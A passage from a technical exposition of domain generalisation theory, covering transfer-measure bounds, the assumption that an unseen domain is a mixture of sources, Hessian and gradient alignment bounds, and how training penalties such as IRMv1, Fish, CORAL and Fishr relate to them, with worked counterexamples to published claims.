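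Even if the minimum risks cancel, subtracting them matters for deciding whether good source predictors remain good in the target. In another example from the same paper, the source has no label noise and half its inputs on each side of zero, while 60% of the target labels are coin flips. The best threshold has an error of 0 in the source and 0.3 in the target. Moving it by $t$ adds $0.5t$ to the source error and only $0.2t$ to the target error, so every near-optimal source threshold is near-optimal in the target too. The one-sided transfer measure is zero, but the realizable one is at least 0.3 because it includes errors that no classifier could avoid.

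### Estimation from samples

With labelled samples from both domains, we can estimate the transfer measure by replacing each risk with its sample average. Zhang and colleagues show that the true value exceeds the estimate by at most twice the sum of the two domains' estimation errors, where a domain's estimation error is the largest gap between true and sample risk over $\Gamma$. For binary classifiers with VC dimension $d$, a standard measure of how flexible a class is, and $n$ examples from each domain, the allowance with probability $1-p$ is

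$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log\frac{en}{d}}+4\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/p)}{2n}}.$$

The threshold classifiers have $d=1$. With 10,000 examples per domain and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.24, which is 30 times the transfer measure of 0.008 in the example. For linear classifiers on 512 features, the allowance exceeds 1, so the guarantee is vacuous. These bounds cover the worst case, so the actual estimation error may be much smaller.

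Developers usually train with cross-entropy even if they care about the error rate, which adds another term to the bound. Suppose the transfer measure for cross-entropy, in bits, is at most $\delta$. According to another result in the paper, the target error rate of a near-optimal source predictor then exceeds the lowest attainable one by at most $\delta+\delta_S$ plus the difference between the lowest target cross-entropy and the lowest target error rate. If the more likely label has probability 0.9 for every input, this difference alone is $0.47-0.10=0.37$.

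The supremum is also hard to find for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues use gradient ascent to search near the trained head for another whose risks differ greatly between two domains. A large gap is evidence that the features do not transfer, but failing to find one does not certify that they do. On PACS, they applied this to features trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, and the search found a head with target accuracy more than 30% lower but roughly the same accuracy on a source domain.

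All of these estimates use labelled target data, so a developer can make them only after collecting that data. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the relation between source and target as unknown in advance and impractical to estimate. A guarantee for an unseen domain must instead bound the transfer measure using source data and an assumption about the target.

### Several sources

The usual assumption is that the target is a mixture of the sources, $\mu_T=\sum_i w_i\mu_i$, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the sources. Risk is an average over examples, so

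$$L_T(h)=\sum_{i=1}^K w_iL_i(h).$$

A single predictor can at best match the lowest risk in every domain at once, so the lowest target risk satisfies

$$L_T^*=\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_i w_iL_i(h)\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}L_i(h)=\sum_i w_iL_i^*.$$

Subtracting this from the previous equation gives

$$\mathcal E_T(h)\ \le\ \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal E_i(h)\ \le\ \max_i\mathcal E_i(h).$$

The excess risk on a mixture of the sources is at most the average of the source excess risks, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. For example, when the sources have hidden-cause means 0 and 0.1, the compromise $b=0.05$ has excess risk 0.0025 on both, so its excess risk is at most 0.0025 on every mixture of them. The bound does not cover the domain with mean 4, where the excess risk is above 15, because that domain is not a mixture of these two sources.

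To bring in the transfer measure, choose any source $j$ as the reference and let $\Gamma$ be its set of near-optimal predictors. Subtract $\mathcal E_j(h)$ from both sides, using the fact that the weights sum to one, and take the supremum:

$$\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,T)\ \le\ \sup_{h\in\Gamma}\sum_i w_i\big[\mathcal E_i(h)-\mathcal E_j(h)\big]\ \le\ \sum_i w_i\,\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,i)\ \le\ \max_{i\ne j}\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,i).$$

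The last step uses $\tau_\Gamma(j\|j)=0$. The other terms cannot be negative, because $\Gamma$ contains predictors whose excess risk on $j$ is zero or arbitrarily close to it. So the transfer measure from a source to any mixture is at most the largest transfer measure from that source to another source, and the developer can estimate these pairwise measures from source data. The derivation does not require convexity or small gradients.

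The bound can be loose if the sources conflict. For example, if two domains have means −1 and 1, each with variance 1, the constant prediction 0 has an excess risk of 1 in each. In an equal mixture of the two, 0 is the best constant prediction, so its excess risk is 0. Its actual risk is 2 in both domains and in the mixture. The excess risk is lower in the mixture only because mixing turns the difference between the means into unavoidable noise.

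### The factor of one half

Chen and colleagues state a bound that is smaller by half. In place of a reference source they use a "centre" $\mu^*$, the distribution that minimises $\max_i\tau_\Gamma(\mu_i\|\mu)$, and they claim that

$$\tau_\Gamma(\mu^*\,\|\,T)\ \le\ \tfrac12\max_{i\ne j}\tau_\Gamma(\mu_j\,\|\,\mu_i).$$

Their proof begins with the mixture argument above, applied to $\mu^*$, which gives $\tau_\Gamma(\mu^*\|T)\le\max_i\tau_\Gamma(\mu^*\|\mu_i)$. The factor ½ comes from the next step. There they posit a distribution $\mu_{\text{mid}}$ between two sources with

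$$\tau_\Gamma(\mu_j\,\|\,\mu_i)=\tau_\Gamma(\mu_j\,\|\,\mu_{\text{mid}})+\tau_\Gamma(\mu_{\text{mid}}\,\|\,\mu_i),$$

and treat the second term as half of the total. They do not construct this distribution. The transfer measure satisfies the triangle inequality, so the left-hand side is never larger than the right-hand side, but there need not be any distribution that makes them equal and splits the total evenly. The proof also needs $\mu^*$ to be close in the direction from the centre to the sources, whereas the definition minimises transfer in the opposite direction.

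The problem with the direction appears when the sources are identical. Let both be the noise-free domain from the second threshold example, so the right-hand side of the claim is zero. The centre could be the shared source distribution or the domain with 60% coin-flip labels. In the coin-flip domain, excess risk rises by $0.2t$ rather than $0.5t$, so the transfer measure from the sources to that domain is also zero. From that domain to the sources, over thresholds within 0.1 of zero, the transfer measure is $0.3\times0.1=0.03$, but the claim requires it to be zero.

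The factor of 1/2 can fail even when the centre has a uniquely determined best prediction. Consider constant predictions between −1 and 1, with $\Gamma$ containing all of them, and two sources with means −1 and 1 and equal variances. By symmetry, the centre has mean 0. The transfer measure from one source to the other is 4, so the claimed bound is 2. But the transfer measure from the centre to either source is 3. The prediction at the opposite end from that source attains this value, because its excess risk is 4 in the source and 1 at the centre.

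If a reference source replaces the centre, the bound holds without the ½, and the results that build on it keep their form. This version is also easier to use, because the developer can measure the risk on a real source but not on a hypothetical centre.

### When is the target a mixture of the sources?

A mixture is a domain we could create by drawing each example at random from one of the existing domains. It is a reasonable model of an unseen domain if the same hospitals keep supplying patients and only each hospital's share changes. It is harder to justify for a new hospital with its own scanner.

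Chen and colleagues say that the assumption "generally holds", but they also list it among their limitations, saying that it may not hold or be verifiable in practice. They mention Gaussian sources as a simple case and note that a mixture of enough Gaussians can approximate any smooth distribution. However, the assumption can fail for a fixed set of Gaussian sources. Suppose two sources have means 0 and 4 and variance 1, and the target has mean 2 and variance 1. A mixture with weight $w$ on the second source has mean $4w$ and variance $1+16w(1-w)$. Matching the target's mean requires $w=\tfrac12$, which gives a variance of 5 and two peaks, with a dip where the target has its only peak. The approximation result lets us choose the components to suit the target, whereas a developer has $K$ fixed sources and can vary only their weights.

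Mixtures also preserve any correlation that all the sources share. If 80% of cows stand in pastures in one source and 90% in another, every mixture has between 80% and 90% of its cows in pastures. A domain in which most cows stand on beaches is therefore outside the hull, although failures in such domains are a main reason for studying domain generalisation.

The assumption is still in use. *Beyond Normal References* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, assumes the target is an exact mixture of the sources. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) defends a version for learned features, arguing that generalisation to unseen domains would otherwise be unattainable. Some restriction on the target is necessary, but it need not be this one. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues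 (2026) also consider the unrestricted problem infeasible, but they instead require every domain to be sufficiently close to a common reference distribution. The derivation above also needs the joint distribution of features and labels to be a mixture, not just the distribution of features. Otherwise the target could have familiar features but entirely different labels.

Bounds for targets near the hull usually add a distance term. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues proved an early bound of this kind in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019). In *MADG* (2023), the added term is zero inside the hull and positive outside it. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance from the target to a source mixture.

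### Comparison with the worst source risk

If the target is a mixture, a much simpler bound is available. Its risk is a weighted average of the source risks, so

$$L_T(h)\ \le\ \max_i L_i(h).$$

In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) use this to show that minimising the worst risk over all mixtures is equivalent to minimising the worst risk over the sources. They therefore argue that allowing mixtures adds no real constraint on learning. The same argument applies to excess risk, since the bound $\mathcal E_T(h)\le\max_i\mathcal E_i(h)$ is attained when the target is the worst source.

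How does the transfer bound compare? For a reference source $j$ and any $h$ in $\Gamma$, it is

$$L_T(h)\ \le\ L_j(h)+L_T^*-L_j^*+\max_{i\ne j}\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,i).$$

If all the sources have the same minimum risk, the transfer bound is never tighter than the worst source risk. The lowest target risk is at least the weighted average of the source minima, so $L_T^*-L_j^*\ge 0$. Each transfer measure is a supremum over $\Gamma$, so it is at least its value at $h$, which is $L_i(h)-L_j(h)$ because the minima are equal. The right-hand side of the bound is therefore at least $\max_iL_i(h)$.

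The transfer-measure bound can be tighter than the worst source risk if the domains differ in noise. Suppose we use constant predictions under squared error, the outcomes in two sources have mean 0 and variances 1 and 9, and the target draws 90% of its examples from the first source and the rest from the second. Each prediction has the same excess risk in every domain, so the transfer measure is zero. With the first source as the reference, the bound at the prediction 0 is $1+1.8-1=1.8$, which is the exact target risk, while the worst source risk is 9. But this calculation requires the lowest achievable target risk, $L_T^*=1.8$, which depends on the unknown mixture weights. A developer who knew the weights could compute the target risk directly. Without them, the best general upper limit on $L_T^*$ is the lowest worst-source risk that any predictor attains, which is also 9 here.

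Noise also affects the choice of predictor, because the noisiest domain can determine the worst risk. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two domains. In one, the outcome is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only available predictions are 0.3 and 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

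| Prediction | Risk, fixed outcome | Risk, coin flip | Worst risk | Worst excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst risk selects 0.6, which gains 0.03 in the noisy domain and loses 0.21 in the other. Minimising the worst excess risk selects 0.3. But excess risk is not always the better criterion. In a second example, the first predictor has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in the two domains. The second has a risk of slightly more than 0.5 in the first domain and exactly 0.4 in the second. The third has risks of 0 and 1, so the lowest risk in the first domain is 0. Minimising the worst excess risk narrowly favours the first predictor over the second, although the first is much worse in the second domain. Agarwal and Zhang consider the second predictor arguably the right choice.

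### What the transfer measure adds

If a developer has already chosen a predictor and measured its excess risk on every source, the bound $\max_i\mathcal E_i(h)$ is at least as tight as any bound from the transfer measure. The transfer measure is useful for bounding the excess risk of all near-optimal predictors at once. With hidden-cause means of 0 and 0.1, every $b$ within 0.05 of the first domain's optimum has an excess risk of at most 0.0025 there. The transfer measure to the second domain is $0.1^2+2\times0.05\times0.1=0.02$, so all these predictors have an excess risk of at most $0.0025+0.02=0.0225$ on every mixture. This guarantee still holds if the developer retrains on the first domain and gets a different predictor that is also within 0.05 of the optimum there. For the single predictor $b=0.05$, the direct bound of 0.0025 is much tighter.

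A statement about a whole set of heads is also a property of the features beneath them, so it can serve as a target for regularisation. Zhang and colleagues train features $\Phi$ and a head $\theta$ to minimise

$$\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}\left\{\frac1K\sum_iL_i(\theta\circ\Phi)+\max_iL_i(\theta'\circ\Phi)-\min_iL_i(\theta'\circ\Phi)\right\}.$$

An adversary moves the head within a neighbourhood of radius $\rho$ to make the source risks as unequal as possible, and training changes the features to reduce the gap. If the objective reaches $\eta$, and moving the head by $\rho$ changes each risk by at most $c\rho$, then every head in the neighbourhood has a risk of at most $\eta+c\rho$ on each source. For targets in the hull of the sources, Zhang and colleagues deduce a bound of $2\eta+c\rho$, but the simple mixture bound gives $\eta+c\rho$ directly. They also show that, for every head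 in the neighbourhood, the risks on any two mixtures of the sources differ by at most $\eta$, a result that is specific to transfer.

Like V-REx, the penalty compares raw risks, so training can lower it by making more errors in the less noisy domain. If the noise-free domain and the one with 60% coin-flip labels are both sources, the penalty is 0.3 even at the best threshold with $\rho=0$. It is also slow to compute, since Zhang and colleagues typically needed 20 or 30 steps of the inner search for each update. Bounds based on gradients and curvature avoid this search by using derivatives of the source risks at a single head.

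## How do gradients and curvature bound the loss in transfer?

Suppose a source domain $S$ and a target domain $T$ have the same best head $\theta^*$. A head close to $\theta^*$ then does well in both domains, so transfer depends only on how much faster the target risk rises than the source risk as the head moves away. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds this difference through the transfer measure, using only the two Hessians at $\theta^*$.

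### Domains with the same best head

Let $\Gamma$ be the set of heads whose source excess risk is at most $\delta_S$. If the source risk is strongly convex with constant $\nu$, then $\Gamma$ lies inside a ball centred at $\theta^*$ with squared radius $\delta=2\delta_S/\nu$.

The next step is to expand both risks in a Taylor series around $\theta^*$. Write $\Delta=\theta-\theta^*$. Both gradients are zero at the shared minimum, which leaves

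$$L_S(\theta)-L_S(\theta^*)=\tfrac12\Delta^\top H_S\Delta+o(\|\Delta\|^2),$$

and the same expression with $H_T$ for the target. Subtracting one from the other and using $\|\Delta\|^2\le\delta$ gives the Hessian alignment theorem:

$$\tau_\Gamma(S\,\|\,T)\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\delta\,\|H_T-H_S\|_2+o(\delta).$$

The spectral norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The term $o(\delta)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $\delta$ as $\delta$ approaches zero.

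Hemati and colleagues print $\delta^2$ where this formula has $\delta$, because they use $\delta$ instead of $\sqrt\delta$ as the radius of the ball. Chen and colleagues have $\delta$ in their version. For small $\delta$, the bound with $\delta^2$ is too low. For example, if $L_S=\frac12\theta^2$, $L_T=\theta^2$ and $\delta_S=0.02$, then $\nu=1$, $\delta=0.04$, and the near-optimal source heads lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The target excess risk exceeds the source excess risk by $\frac12\theta^2$, which reaches 0.02 at the ends of this interval. The formula with $\delta$ gives exactly this value, while the one with $\delta^2$ gives 0.0008.

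In linear regression with the loss $\frac12(\theta\cdot x-y)^2$, the Hessian is $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, the matrix of second moments of the features, so the Hessian difference measures how these moments differ between source and target. Suppose two uncorrelated features with mean zero both have variance 1 in the target, but the second has variance only 0.01 in the source. The source data hardly constrain the second weight, so at $\delta_S=0.02$ it can be off by 2. This error adds 0.02 to the source loss and 2 to the target loss. The theorem gives the difference exactly, since $\nu=0.01$, $\delta=4$ and $\frac12\times4\times0.99=1.98$.

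The bound is looser when the target loss is flatter than the source loss. If $L_S=\theta^2$ and $L_T=\frac12\theta^2$, no head has a higher excess risk in the target than in the source, so the transfer measure is zero. The bound is still 0.01, because the norm of the Hessian difference does not depend on its sign.

Cross-entropy with a linear head is convex but not strongly convex. Hemati and colleagues describe convexity and differentiability as easy to satisfy in this setting, but adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes no prediction, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction. An L2 penalty makes the loss strongly convex, though the constant may be tiny. If the penalty supplies $\nu=0.0001$, a tolerance of $\delta_S=0.02$ allows heads up to 20 units from $\theta^*$, and a Taylor expansion around $\theta^*$ may be useless at that distance.

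The theorem also assumes that the target has the same best head as the source, which a developer cannot know. Chen and colleagues assume instead that the target is a mixture of the sources and that the sources have an invariant optimal predictor. A head that minimises every source risk also minimises the risk of every mixture, so the target then has the same best head automatically. With a source $j$ as the reference, the bound becomes

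$$\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,T)\ \le\ \tfrac12\,\delta\,\max_{i\ne j}\|H_i-H_j\|_F+o(\delta).$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm and is easier to compute.

In this version, $\Gamma$ contains only heads with excess risk at most $\delta_S$ in *every* source. Their excess risk is therefore at most $\delta_S on every mixture, and so is the transfer measure. The Hessian term equals $\delta_S\|H_i-H_j\|_F/\nu$, which is smaller than $\delta_S$ only if $\|H_i-H_j\|_F<\nu$. The theorem is more useful with the original choice of $\Gamma$, which requires near-optimality in only one source and so covers heads that a developer never tested on the other sources.

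### The remainder

The notation $o(\delta)$ does not bound the remainder at any particular $\delta$. The remainder is zero when both risks are quadratic. But let $L_S=\frac12\theta^2$ and $L_T=\frac12\theta^2+100\,\theta^4$, again with $\delta=0.04$. The two Hessians agree at $\theta^*=0$, so the Hessian term is zero, but at $\theta=0.2$ the target excess risk exceeds the source excess risk by 0.16.

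Chen and colleagues extend the expansion to any order $N\ge2$ for which the derivatives exist:

$$\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,T)\ \le\ \max_{i\ne j}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{\delta^{n/2}}{n!}\,\big\|\nabla^nL_i(\theta^*)-\nabla^nL_j(\theta^*)\big\|_F+o(\delta^{N/2}).$$

Here $\nabla^n L$ is the array of all $n$-th derivatives. (The printed theorem also raises each norm to the power $n$, but this power is absent from the proof and would make the bound too small whenever the norms are below 1.) In the example, the fourth derivatives differ by 2,400, which gives the missing $2400\times0.04^2/24=0.16$.

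Adding higher-order terms improves the approximation but still leaves a remainder of unknown size. If no third directional derivative of either risk exceeds $M$ anywhere in the ball, Taylor's theorem bounds the remainder after the Hessian term by $M\delta^{3/2}/3$. In the example, $M=480$, so the bound is 1.28, which is valid but eight times too large.

A developer can find $M$ in advance for two-class logistic regression. Chen and colleagues show that the $n$-th derivative of the cross-entropy on one example is a polynomial in the predicted probability $p$ times the $n$-fold product of the feature vector with itself. For $n=3$ the polynomial is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, whose absolute value is at most 0.097. If no feature vector is longer than $R$, then $M\le0.097R^3$, and the remainder is at most about $0.032\,R^3\delta^{3/2}$.

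### A compromise head

Without a shared optimum, the gradients no longer vanish at any single head, and the argument that confines $\Gamma$ to a ball can fail. Strong convexity now gives

$$L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta^*)\ \ge\ (\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta^*)+\frac{\nu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2 .$$

If the first term on the right is negative in every domain, a head can be far from $\theta^*$ and still have lower risk in all of them. For example, let $L_1=\frac12\theta^2$, $L_2=(\theta-0.3)^2$ and $\theta^*=1$. The heads whose risk exceeds that of $\theta^*$ by at most $\delta_S=0.02$ in both domains range from −0.41 to 1.01. The most distant is 1.41 from $\theta^*$, although $\sqrt\delta$ is only 0.2.

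Chen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a *weakly Pareto-optimal* centre, meaning a head that no other head beats in every domain at once. In the example these are the heads from 0 to 0.3, since moving within that interval lowers one risk and raises the other. For convex risks, the condition is equivalent to a statement about gradients:

$$\max_i\,(\theta-\theta^*)\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta^*)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every head }\theta .$$

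So whichever way we move from $\theta^*$, the gradient term is non-negative in at least one domain. Risk in that domain rises by at least $\frac{\nu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. Heads in $\Gamma$ raise no domain's risk by more than $\delta_S$, so $\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\delta$, as before.

The equivalence requires convexity. Chen and colleagues give the counterexample $L_1=\sin\theta$ and $L_2=\theta^3$ at $\theta=0$. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the gradient condition holds, but $\theta=-0.5$ has lower risk in both domains. Their definitions are also circular, because they compare $\theta^*$ only with heads in $\Gamma$ and then define $\Gamma$ in terms of $\theta^*$. Comparing $\theta^*$ with all heads, as above, removes the circularity.

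There are usually many weakly Pareto-optimal heads. Chen and colleagues choose one that minimises the largest gradient norm, $\max_i\|\nabla L_i(\theta)\|$, and this is the compromise head $\theta^*$ in their theorem.

### The three terms

Let $\theta_i^*$ be the best head for domain $i$, and let $G_i=L_i(\theta^*)-L_i(\theta_i^*)$ be the *optimality gap*, the price that domain $i$ pays for the compromise. The excess risk near $\theta^*$ is then

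$$\mathcal E_i(\theta)=G_i+\Delta\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H_i\Delta+o(\|\Delta\|^2).$$

Subtracting the same expression for domain $j$ and taking the largest value over the ball gives

$$\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,i)\ \le\ (G_i-G_j)+\sqrt\delta\,\big\|\nabla L_i(\theta^*)-\nabla L_j(\theta^*)\big\|+\tfrac12\,\delta\,\|H_i-H_j\|+o(\delta).$$

The first term is the difference in optimality gaps, and it does not vanish as the ball shrinks. The second accounts for the risks rising in different directions, and the third for different curvature. If the domains share an optimum, the first two terms are zero and the bound reduces to the Hessian alignment theorem. For a target in the convex hull, the transfer measure from $j$ to the target is at most the largest of these pairwise bounds with $j$ fixed.

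In their published version of this result, Chen and colleagues multiply the pairwise bound by an extra ½, a factor that does not hold in general. Their theorem subtracts one optimality gap from the other, as here, but their proof adds them. Adding is valid because the gaps are never negative, but it gives a larger bound.

Approximate invariance enters through the second term. If every gradient at $\theta^*$ has length at most $g$, the gradient difference is at most $2g$. The optimality gaps are then small as well, because a head with gradient at most $g$ has excess risk at most $g^2/(2\nu)$. Dropping $-G_j$ gives

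$$\tau_\Gamma(j\,\|\,i)\ \le\ \frac{g^2}{2\nu}+2g\sqrt\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta\,\|H_i-H_j\|+o(\delta).$$

The guarantee therefore degrades gradually as $g$ grows from zero, and nothing breaks at the point where exact invariance ends.

But $g$ must bound the gradients at $\theta^*$ itself. Chen and colleagues assume only that *some* head has all its gradients below $g$, and that head may not be weakly Pareto-optimal. Take a head with two weights $a$ and $b$, and let

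$$L_1=\tfrac12(a^2+b^2),\qquad L_2=\tfrac12\big((a-1)^2+10(b-1)^2\big).$$

At $(0,1)$ the gradients are $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, both of length 1, so the assumption holds with $g=1$. But this head is not weakly Pareto-optimal, because a small increase in $a$ and an equal decrease in $b$ would lower both risks. Among weakly Pareto-optimal heads, the smallest value of the larger gradient norm is 1.04, at $(\frac12,\frac{10}{11})$. The discrepancy is small here, and a developer can avoid it by measuring the gradients at the head that the bound uses.

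### A worked example

The one-parameter domains $L_1=\frac12\theta^2$ and $L_2=(\theta-0.3)^2$ have their best heads at 0 and 0.3 and curvatures of 1 and 2, so $\nu=1$. Their gradients, $\theta$ and $2(\theta-0.3)$, are equal and opposite at $\theta^*=0.2$, with values of 0.2 and −0.2, so $g=0.2$. The optimality gaps there are 0.02 and 0.01. If $\delta_S=0.02$, then $\delta=0.04$ and the ball runs from 0 to 0.4.

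| Direction | Gap difference | Gradient term | Hessian term | Bound | True maximum over the ball | True maximum over $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 to domain 2 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Domain 2 to domain 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.040 |

The bound from domain 1 to domain 2 is exact for the ball. The extreme head is 0, which is perfect in domain 1 and has a risk of 0.09 in domain 2. The bound in the other direction is too large by 0.04 because domain 1's lower curvature should count as −0.02 instead of +0.02. If both domains had their minimum at 0, only the Hessian term would remain, and the bound would be 0.02 in both directions.

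The last column shows how much the ball itself loosens the bounds. The heads in $\Gamma$ range only from about 0.127 to 0.283, so the true transfer measures are much smaller than either bound. Strong convexity with a single constant allows for a curvature of 1 in every domain, although domain 2 has a curvature of 2. It also leaves out the gradients, which in this example increase the risk in one domain or the other as soon as the head moves away from 0.2.

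Suppose the unseen domain is an exact copy of domain 2, which is a mixture with all its weight on one source. With domain 1 as the reference, the pairwise bound guarantees that the target risk at the compromise head is at most $L_1(0.2)+0.09=0.11$, since both minimum risks are zero. The actual risk is 0.01. The worst source risk at $\theta^*$ is 0.02, which also bounds the risk on every mixture.

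The transfer bound is weaker because it covers all the heads in the ball, including the head 0. It is loose here even for a bound on a set of heads. The definition of $\Gamma$ implies, without using derivatives, that every head in $\Gamma$ has risk at most $L_i(\theta^*)+\delta_S \le 0.04$ in each source.

The expansion is more useful for a question that cannot be answered from the source risks at $\theta^*$. Suppose the developer trains on domain 1 alone, to within 0.02 of its optimum, and wants to know how any resulting head might perform in domain 2. The ball is now centred at 0 and runs from −0.2 to 0.2. At 0 the gap in domain 2 is 0.09 and the gradients differ by 0.6, so the bound is $0.09+0.2\times0.6+0.02=0.23$. The worst case is the head −0.2, which has a risk of 0.02 in domain 1 and 0.25 in domain 2, a difference of exactly 0.23.

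The sizes of the terms also suggest reducing the gradient term first, and matching curvature mainly once the domains nearly share an optimal head. In the form with $g$, the Hessian term exceeds the gradient term only if $g<\frac14\sqrt\delta\,\|H_i-H_j\|$. In this example the threshold is 0.05, a quarter of the actual $g$. Shrinking the tolerance $\delta_S$ lowers the threshold further, because the Hessian term is proportional to $\delta$ and the gradient term to $\sqrt\delta$.

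### Which penalty shrinks which term

Chen and colleagues use the bound to organise training methods with different origins. The table follows their account and that of Hemati and colleagues. IGA is the gradient-variance penalty of Koyama and Yamaguchi.

| Method | Quantity that training changes | Part of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1, with a full head | Size of each domain's gradient | Optimality gaps and gradient term |
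| IGA | Variance of the gradients across domains | Gradient term |
| Fish | Inner products between domains' gradients | Gradient term, indirectly |
| AND-mask | Updates to weights whose gradients differ in sign | Gradient term, indirectly |
| CORAL | Differences between feature covariances | Hessian term, approximately |
| Fishr | Differences in how much per-example gradients vary | Hessian term, diagonal only |
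| HGP, Hutchinson | Gradient differences and an estimate of Hessian differences | Gradient and Hessian terms |
| CMA | Gradient differences and exact Hessian differences | Gradient and Hessian terms |

**IRMv1.** With a full head, the IRMv1 penalty is the average squared gradient norm. In the worked example it is smallest at 0.24, where the gradients are 0.24 and −0.12. This is slightly above the compromise at 0.2 because the penalty uses an average and the theorem uses the maximum. The original penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues is less closely related to the bound. It fixes the head at 1, so it can be zero even when the full gradient, and therefore $g$, is large.

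In the worked example, both gradients equal 0.6 at $\theta=0.6$, so a gradient-matching penalty on their differences is zero there. But the optimality gaps are 0.18 and 0.09, and a small decrease in $\theta$ would lower both risks. The transfer measure compares how excess risk changes from one domain to another, so a slope that all domains share cancels out, even though it still adds to the risk in every domain.

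The ERM loss discourages such heads, but a heavy penalty can outweigh it. Suppose we minimise the average risk plus $\alpha$ times the variance of the gradients. The solution is

$$\theta=\frac{0.3+0.3\,\alpha}{1.5+0.5\,\alpha},$$

which is 0.2 at $\alpha=0$ and approaches 0.6 as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha=1$ it reaches 0.3, the edge of the Pareto-optimal interval. At $\alpha=3$ it is 0.4, which is worse than 0.3 in both domains. A strong gradient-matching penalty on fixed features can therefore move the head out of the region where the theorem applies.

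At a weakly Pareto-optimal head, the domains' gradients cannot be nearly equal and still large. Some weighted average of them is zero, so no gradient is longer than the largest difference between any two, and gradients that match exactly must all be zero. Gradient matching therefore supports the guarantee if the developer also checks that the average gradient is small.

Fish rewards large inner products between gradients, which favours long gradients as well as similar ones. In the worked example, the inner product is $2\theta(\theta-0.3)$, which equals −0.04 at the compromise head, 0.36 at $\theta=0.6$ and 194 at $\theta=10$. If its weight in the objective exceeds 3/8, the objective has no minimum and minimising it makes the head grow without bound.

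The practical version of Fish avoids second derivatives by training a copy of the model on the domains one after another, then moving the original part of the way towards the copy. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, found that the angle between Fish's updates and the domains' own gradients fluctuated considerably on coloured digits and on PACS, which they attribute to the sequential updates. Their alternative trains a separate copy of the model on each domain and averages the resulting updates, which gives an ERM-like direction. It then searches for the update that maximises agreement with the domain it agrees with least. This update can differ from the average by at most a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the average's length, so at $\kappa=0$ the method reduces to ERM.

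AND-mask changes a weight only if all domains' gradients for that weight have the same sign. In the worked example, with small steps, a head that starts at 1 stops at 0.3, where the signs begin to differ, and a head that starts at −1 stops at 0. Both end points are weakly Pareto-optimal, but the starting point, not the size of the gradients, determines which one the method reaches.

A recent variant for language models, *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, replaces the yes-or-no rule with a smooth one. It trains a small model on groups of problems that have the same logical structure but come from mathematics, medicine, law and science. It multiplies each weight's average gradient by $\exp(-\tau V)$, where $V$ is the variance of that weight's gradient across the four subjects and $\tau$ here is a constant, set to 0.5. (The method shares the abbreviation IGA with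 Koyama and Yamaguchi's penalty.) Because the multiplier is never zero, the masked gradient is zero exactly where the ordinary average gradient is, provided that gradients are exact and nothing else about the update changes. In the worked example, that point is again 0.2. The mask changes the path of training, but it can change where training ends only if training stops early, the multipliers vary between batches or the risk has several minima.

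CORAL matches feature covariances across domains without using labels. For linear regression on features with equal means, this matches the Hessians exactly. For cross-entropy, it matches them only approximately, because the Hessian weights each example by its predicted probabilities. Even an exact match does not ensure that the domains share an optimal head. For example, if a feature $X$ has variance 1 in both domains, but $Y=X$ in one and $Y=-X$ in the other, the Hessians are identical but the best heads have weights 1 and −1.

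Fishr relies on a link between gradient variance and curvature. In logistic regression with two classes, an example with a single feature $x$, label $y$ and predicted probability $p$ has gradient $(p-y)x$ and second derivative $p(1-p)x^2$. If the label is positive with probability $p$, the variance of the gradient is also $p(1-p)x^2$, so either quantity can be used in place of the other. The match fails if the predicted probabilities are wrong. For example, if the classifier predicts $p=0.9$ but the true probability is 0.7, the gradient variance is $0.21x^2$ and the curvature is $0.09x^2$. A classifier that depends on a spurious correlation is likely to predict wrong probabilities in at least some domains.

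Hemati and colleagues propose two other estimates. The first, HGP, compares the products $H_i\nabla L_i$, which take two rounds of backpropagation to compute and don't require forming the Hessian. But the product tends to zero as the gradient does, so near the end of training it is close to zero whether or not the Hessians agree. The second, named after Hutchinson's method, estimates the Hessian's diagonal by averaging $r\odot(H_ir)$ over random vectors $r$ with entries of 1 and −1, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average. Hemati and colleagues use 100 random vectors per domain.

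Comparing only the diagonals of two domains' Hessians can miss an important difference. Suppose two features have variance 1 in both domains, but their correlation is 0.9 in one and −0.9 in the other. In linear regression, the two Hessians then have identical diagonals, but the spectral norm of their difference is 1.8.

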